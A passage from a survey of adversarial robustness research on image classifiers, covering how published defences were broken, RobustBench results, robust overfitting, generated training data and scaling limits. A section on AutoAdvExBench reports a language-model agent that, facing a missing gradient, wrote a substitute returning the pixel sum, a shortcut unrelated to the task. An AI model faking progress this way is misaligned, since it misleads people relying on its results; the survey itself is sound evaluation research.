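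Most of one ensemble's apparent robustness came from poor attack settings. Pang and colleagues had trained several networks together with a loss that rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes, and claimed 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues lowered accuracy to 26% by tripling the attack's step size, to 10% by raising the number of steps to 250, and to 7% by running the attack three times. They then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the decision boundary towards it, which lowered accuracy to 0% after a few repetitions.

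Verma and Swami's defence, another ensemble, gives each class a binary code and trains one network to predict each bit. Its implementation passed the outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that was numerically unstable and made the gradients unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations and attacked each wrong class in turn from five starting points, which reduced accuracy from a reported 57% to under 5% at a budget of 0.031.

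The original paper had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can beat random guessing on identical images, so the attack must have been failing. Verma and Swami had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients.

An attack can also fail because it optimises the wrong objective, even if it averages correctly over a defence's randomness. Roth and colleagues' detector rejects an image if adding noise changes the network's scores too much. PGD with EOT rarely evaded it, because PGD pushes the network towards extreme confidence in the wrong class, which the detector flags. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the adversarial image's logits match those of a clean image from another class. With EOT added to this objective, the attack always fooled the classifier and evaded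 the detector, whereas Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

In the third survey, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study, 13 of 49 deterministic models lost more than ten points from their reported accuracy, and eight of those lost more than thirty. Most of the others lost less than seven. Randomised defences did worse, with seven of nine results falling by more than ten points. These counts may be too low. AutoAttack covered four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, and it only partly succeeded on two that their attacks broke completely.

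### Which defences were attacked, and which were not

The surveys chose their targets differently. The 2018 study covers nearly all the defences at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. It left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. One of its seven failures was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its authors said they had not intended as a defence.

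Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences in their 2020 survey for variety. They kept only one of any two that shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, and they reported every defence they had selected. The thirteen defences were not a random sample, so circumventing all of them shows that failure is common across different designs but does not give a failure rate. If they had been a random sample, the result would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 79% of such defences can be circumvented.

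The surveys also provide less evidence about combined defences than their totals suggest. Among the nine papers from 2018, Athalye and colleagues report attacks on only two components, thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, in combination with Mądry's PGD training. Four of the thirteen evaluations from 2020 involved some form of adversarial training. Of these six cases, four were less robust than PGD adversarial training, PixelDefend matched it, and Mixup Inference was slightly more robust than the network it was added to.

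A component that has been broken by itself may still make an adversarially trained network more robust. Tramèr and colleagues left this possibility open for Roth's detector. They expected their logit-matching attack to work poorly on an adversarially trained classifier, because it is hard to make such a classifier's logits for one image match those of an image from another class.

Croce and Hein's 49 models represent fewer than 49 independent ideas, because several papers contributed more than one network. Six of the nine randomised results come from three networks in a single paper, each tested at two budgets. Some designers did not answer Croce and Hein's requests or could not supply a model, and it is impossible to tell from the counts whether their defences were weaker or stronger than those in the survey.

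Many published defences are difficult for others to test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched 612,495 preprints and selected 211 papers that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the defences from only 46, or 22%. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions, so a failure to run is no evidence that a defence was weak, but independent researchers could not attack most of these defences without considerable extra work.

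Researchers also have little incentive to attack a single obscure defence. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers seldom count breaking one such defence as a research contribution, and that published attack papers usually break many defences at once. A failed attack is probably even less likely to be published. The lack of a published break is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, particularly if its designers claimed only a modest gain.

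### A new ensemble defence from 2024

More recent defences have failed in familiar ways. Several diffusion purifiers and other test-time defences lost much of their claimed robustness after 2022. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a different kind of defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", and claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also reported that adding adversarial training raised robustness further. The defence works in three steps:

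1. Shrink the image to several resolutions, add noise, enlarge each copy to full size and add noise again. The network receives all the copies together.
2. Attach a small classifier to several of the network's internal layers, so that each layer produces its own logits.
3. Combine the logits with a rule called CrossMax. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, then subtract each class's highest remaining score across the layers. The class's final score is its third-highest value among the layers.

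CrossMax prevents one or two unusual layers from deciding the result, but it also hides progress from an attacker. Here are two classes and four layers:

| Layer | Logits for cat and dog | Scores after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 0, −2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 0, −1 |
| 3 | 1, 4 | −3, 0 |
| 4 | 5, 2 | 0, −3 |

The third-highest scores are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the network predicts "cat", although layer 3 strongly favours "dog". If an attack raises layer 4's dog logit from 2 to 2.9, the final dog score stays at −2, whereas a plain average of the logits would rise. This insensitivity to small changes probably explains much of the gradient masking that independent evaluators found.

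Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it at 8/255. The original attack succeeded only 60% of the time on the binarisation test, well short of the 95% needed to pass. Zhang and colleagues then added corrections one after another, testing each version on 100 images:

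| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples made with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a different loss and more averaging | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from making the adversarial examples on a version of the defence without CrossMax and then passing them to the full defence. If CrossMax had been the source of robustness, these examples should have failed. Every technique in the table already existed when Fort and Lakshminarayanan published their defence.

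They had argued for the defence partly on the basis of how its gradients look. When an attack has no limit on the perturbation and targets the class "cat", it produces an image resembling a cat, as it does on adversarially trained networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that ME-Net also had interpretable gradients, despite its low robustness.

The re-evaluation needed a correction. Its first version reported results from a multi-stage attack that measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the perturbations grew to as much as ten times the permitted size. Fort found the error. For the revised version, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images and checked them against the originals with a separate program.

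They did not test the defence in combination with adversarial training, because its designers had released neither the adversarially trained models nor the code to train them. The results therefore refute the claim only for the defence without adversarial training. If the inner attack ran through CrossMax without averaging over the noise, the combination could well have the same problem as ME-Net, but only an attack on those models could confirm this.

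### Language models that write the attacks

If breaking a defence mostly requires known techniques and patience, software might do some of the work. In 2023, Carlini published an attack, developed with the help of a language model, on a defence called AI-Guardian. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether language model agents can break defences on their own by reading the code, running programs and revising their attacks.

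The benchmark contains 51 working implementations from the 46 papers and 24 simplified versions of published defences from a Google training course. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if it lowers accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues found that general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so they built one that works through four stages: running the defence, obtaining gradients, making a one-step attack work and extending that attack to PGD.

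The best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified versions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13.

Old software caused many of the failures. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version lacks. Failures caused by obfuscated gradients matter more here. When the gradient existed but pointed in an unhelpful direction, the agent never found the right correction. In one case, it got around a missing gradient by writing a substitute that returned the sum of the pixels, which is unrelated to the classifier's decision. Supplying a published attack on the same defence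 did not significantly improve the success rate.

These figures are for models from early 2025, and later models may do better. The attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so agents could eventually test the many defences that human evaluators don't have time for. Carlini and colleagues caution that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not definitively refute the published version, because they may have simplified it or chosen poor settings when getting it to run.

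The benchmark's definition of success is also too coarse for judging combined defences. Mądry's network has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so an attack would have to push its accuracy below 43.57% to succeed, and AutoAttack leaves it at 44.04%. A combined defence with the same two accuracies would count as unbroken even if its designers had claimed 60% accuracy under attack and the added component contributed nothing.

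## Additions to adversarial training that keep their gains

Several additions to PGD adversarial training still improve on it after years of attacks. Most change the training data, the size of the network or how training updates the weights. RobustBench lists scores for nearly all of them under the same test.

### What RobustBench accepts and records

When Croce and colleagues set up the leaderboard, there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, and it was often unclear which methods worked. They accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

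- Its output generally has a non-zero gradient with respect to the input.
- Its forward pass is deterministic.
- Its forward pass contains no optimisation loop.

These conditions exclude thermometer encoding, randomised defences such as ME-Net, and purifiers that optimise each image at test time. Croce and colleagues argue that such defences often hinder gradient-based attacks without adding much robustness, so a fixed test like AutoAttack would overrate them. They make an exception for defences with a proof of robustness. The exclusion reflects a limit of the test and doesn't show that a particular defence fails.

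Each entry has an AutoAttack score and a "best known" score, which is the lowest recorded in any evaluation. Outsiders can submit results from adaptive attacks. In April 2026, the best known score was below the AutoAttack score for 16 of the 99 entries. Eleven of these are ordinary networks, which lost at most 0.13 points. The other five combine several networks or contain an added component, and they lost between 0.37 and 11.1 points. k-WTA lost the most, falling from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators restarted Square Attack 30 times. A second MeanSparse network fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, about two points below the same network without MeanSparse.

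RobustBench's "best known" column is incomplete. It still lists 66.56% for one network, although Liu and colleagues reduced that network's score to 66.53%. The leaderboard's warning about unreliable AutoAttack scores is also incomplete. It appears on k-WTA and Stable Neural ODE, but apparently not on either MeanSparse network.

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in April 2026 was a WideResNet-94-16 (depth 94, width factor 16) from 2024, with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. For ImageNet at 4/255, the project's list of released models, whose latest entries date from 2024, ranks a Swin-L transformer first with 59.68%. It was trained with MIMIR, a method that uses masked images. Another adversarially trained Swin-L scores 59.56%, a difference of six images if the test used 5,000, as in the project's example command. On the smaller Swin-B, MIMIR is behind by 0.26 points, so these results show no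 clear benefit from it.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get much worse, as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks behave differently. They repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Meanwhile, the loss on adversarial versions of the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, and they found it on every dataset they tried:

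| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Early stopping avoids the loss of robust accuracy by keeping the weights from the best point in training. Choosing that point by accuracy on the test images would bias the result upward, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. On an 18-layer ResNet, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% when they chose by test accuracy.

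Early stopping also explains most of TRADES's published lead of more than nine percentage points over Mądry's network. The TRADES paper reported the accuracy of an early checkpoint. In Rice and colleagues' reproduction, TRADES fell from 55.9% at its best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end of training. PGD adversarial training leads by about one percentage point when both methods stop at their best checkpoints, and TRADES leads by about the same margin when both run to the end.

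Under AutoAttack, PGD training with early stopping scored 53.42% and TRADES scored 53.08%, but RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-20 for PGD and a WideResNet-34-10, which is half as wide, for TRADES. The TRADES network was also attacked with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255. Three later methods have RobustBench entries for both widths, and the wider network scores 0.71 to 0.79 points higher each time. Subtracting that difference from the PGD result would put TRADES about 0.4 points ahead, which is too little to establish a gain from one network per method.

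Researchers who compare a new early-stopped network with Mądry's 44.04% could therefore report a gain of eight or nine points even if their defence added nothing useful. ME-Net's baseline of about 45% may also have been weak, since Rice and colleagues' 18-layer network reached 53.3% with early stopping alone, though under only ten steps of PGD. Rice and colleagues argue that early stopping can match virtually all the gains claimed for newer methods, including logit pairing and feature denoising. Their direct comparison is with TRADES, so the claim is less certain for the other methods.

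Baselines still vary widely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack for PGD training on an 18-layer ResNet, almost three points more than Mądry's much larger network. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.54 points, so a half-point gain between two single networks means little. At a budget of 16/255, the same kind of training reached 22.29%. The best CIFAR-10 network with logit pairing that Mosbach and colleagues tested reached 10.5%, although the networks and attacks differ. On ImageNet at 4/255, two adversarially trained ResNet-50s on RobustBench score 29.22% and 34.96%.

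### Unlabelled images and pre-training

If a network overfits to the adversarial examples of its training images, more images should help. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs similar to those in CIFAR-10. An ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 predicted their labels, and the robust network then trained on both sets. Some of the predicted labels are wrong, but the network still learns from the images how real pictures vary. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

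Rice and colleagues tested this addition on the 18-layer ResNet alongside several standard remedies for overfitting. The attack was ten-step PGD at 8/255:

| Addition to PGD training | Best during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| None, with early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on the absolute size of the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on the squared size of the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
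| Cutout (hiding a random patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 images with guessed labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the additional images clearly improved on early stopping, by 6.5 points. Early stopping was still necessary with them because robust accuracy fluctuated strongly from one pass to the next, even late in training.

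The gain from additional real images also holds under stronger attacks. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without these images. The model's best known robust accuracy on RobustBench is 65.87% with them and 57.14% without. Clean accuracy also rose, from 85.29% to 91.10%, and few defences improve both scores by this much.

In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using additional data for pre-training. They train a network adversarially on a larger labelled dataset, then continue adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so the network starts the second stage with features that already resist perturbations. Their WideResNet-28-10 scored 54.92% under AutoAttack, 1.5 points more than the larger early-stopped PGD network.

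The evidence for pre-training is weaker than for unlabelled images because this comparison is not controlled. The pre-trained network scored 57.4% in its designers' own evaluation, while Rice and colleagues' early-stopped WideResNet-28-10 scored 57.7% under a 20-step PGD attack without pre-training. The leaderboard has no AutoAttack result for Rice and colleagues' network. Pre-training may well help on a small dataset, but the gain over a well-trained baseline is probably only a few points.

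*Adversarial Robustness: From Self-Supervised Pre-Training to Fine-Tuning* (2020) uses a related method that first trains on images without labels. It scored 51.56% with an ensemble of three ResNet-50s. A single ResNet-50 with adversarial training alone scored 49.25%, so averaging three networks could explain the difference.

### Generated training images

Real images that resemble a dataset are not always available, but a diffusion model can generate synthetic ones. The designer trains the model on the original images, generates millions of new labelled images, and mixes them with the originals during adversarial training. Unlike diffusion purification, this method does not use the diffusion model at test time, so the attacker faces an ordinary network.

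RobustBench has results for the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, with different sets of additional images:

| Additional images | Year | Clean | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from better diffusion models | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

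The training recipes changed between these papers, so the images may not account for all of the 13.6-point gain. But the gain is far larger than the effect of any recipe change measured on the leaderboard with data and architecture held fixed.

The quality of the images matters as much as their number. On a WideResNet-28-10, 20 million images from newer diffusion models gave 67.31% robust accuracy, while 100 million from older ones gave 63.38%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network entirely on generated images. The network kept 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, more than the best earlier network, which had also trained on real images.

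### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights and moves it slightly towards the current ones after every update:

$$\bar\theta \;\leftarrow\; \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The averaged weights θ̄ then form the final network. Bartoldson and colleagues use τ = 0.995, so the influence of any one set of weights halves about every 138 updates. Averaging smooths out the fluctuations between updates and adds almost no overhead. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the same architecture scored 61.56% without averaging and 62.54% with it. This comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the gain is about twice the standard deviation between runs of the smaller ResNet.

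Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies the min-max idea to the weights as well as the image. After the inner attack has found the adversarial examples x′, the training step continues as follows:

1. Shift the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on x′.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights.
3. Undo the shift, and use that gradient to update the original weights.

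Training then favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. Suppose a small shift in the weights raises the adversarial training loss from 0.8 to 1.6 at one setting, but only from 1.0 to 1.1 at another. Ordinary adversarial training favours the first setting, while weight perturbation favours the second. The second may also do better on new images, because its low loss depends less on an exact fit to the training set.

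On a WideResNet-34-10 without extra data, weight perturbation scored 56.17%, about three points more than TRADES on the same architecture. On a WideResNet-28-10 with extra real images, it scored 60.04%, only half a point more than Carmon's network. Each comparison is between networks from different papers. The smaller gain with extra images fits the idea that weight perturbation mainly reduces overfitting, which those images already do.

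### Larger networks and the limits of scaling

Larger networks are more robust, but mainly when trained on enough data. With 100 million generated images, accuracy rose from 58.50% on an 18-layer ResNet to 63.38% on a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% on a WideResNet-70-16. Without additional images, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied this relationship by training WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the resulting loss with a formula from research on language models:

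$$L(N, D) \;=\; \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, while E is the loss that remains no matter how large they get. In the version that accounts for image quality, better images lower both B and E.

Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Under the formula, the best way to use more computation is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With 100 times the computation, for example, the best network would have about nine times as many weights and train on eleven times as many images.

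By this measure, the previous best CIFAR-10 network was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a smaller network, a WideResNet-82-8, on more images. It had 79 million weights, less than a third as many as the larger network, and scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69%. They then used more computation to train the WideResNet-94-16 that led the leaderboard in April 2026. They trained it on 500 million samples, drawn partly from 300 million different generated images.

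The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors used for AI training in 2024. The leading network took a little over 10²¹ operations. The extrapolation spans nearly nine orders of magnitude, so it is very uncertain, and it applies only to this training method and family of networks. But it suggests that scale alone will not bring robust accuracy close to clean accuracy with any practical amount of computation.

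### Human accuracy on the same images

To interpret the predicted limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions, then the clean ones. If people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on all 10,000 is 90.46%. GPT-4 would have reached 85.31%.

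They classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because too few of the judges (the people and GPT-4) recognised the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

The human average may match the predicted limit so closely partly by coincidence. Three researchers are a small and unrepresentative sample. Their accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images works out at about 64%, roughly 25% lower than on the clean versions. They must therefore have mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean images too, because some were hard to recognise even before the attack. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the human score does not show how well people would resist an attack aimed at them.

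The results still weaken the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters the correct label. Attacks on robust networks seem to alter the correct label more often, because these networks respond to features that people also use. Perfect robust accuracy at this budget may therefore be the wrong goal.

### Why these gains last

More images, pre-training, averaged weights, perturbed weights and larger networks all leave the classifier with ordinary gradients that an attacker can use. The inner attack still uses the loss for the correct label, so there is no obvious reason for the loss it finds to fall further short of the true worst loss. Croce and Hein found that accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.97 points below the reported figure for Carmon's network and 2.48 points below it for the pre-trained network, about the same drop as for Mądry's network.

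However, using an ordinary network at test time does not guarantee that a defence keeps its gains, as feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training showed. MMA training, which tries to increase each image's distance from the decision boundary, also produced a network that kept 50.12% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 41.44% under the full set of attacks. ClusTR, which trains a network's features to form clusters, scores 0.00% on RobustBench with a standard WideResNet-28-10.

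Some new loss functions have kept their gains under stronger attacks, but the gains are small. Geometry-aware reweighting, which gives some training images more weight than others, reaches 59.64% robust accuracy on a WideResNet-28-10 with additional real images. That is 0.11 points above Carmon's network, at a slightly smaller perturbation budget. The decoupled Kullback–Leibler loss, a revised form of the term that TRADES uses, reaches 67.73% with 20 million generated images, compared with 67.31% for the same architecture and number of images without it.

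The leading network's recipe includes generated images, the TRADES loss, label smoothing, weight averaging and the smooth activation SiLU. Its 73.71% is therefore the result of the whole combination, and a fair test of a new component would have to add it to that recipe and change nothing else.

Components that stay in the classifier can also raise its clean accuracy without making it more robust. MixedNUTS combines a highly accurate network with a robust one trained on 50 million generated images. MixedNUTS reports that the combination kept 69.71% accuracy under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. That is one point below the WideResNet-70-16 it appears to build on, but its clean accuracy is almost two points higher, at 95.19%.
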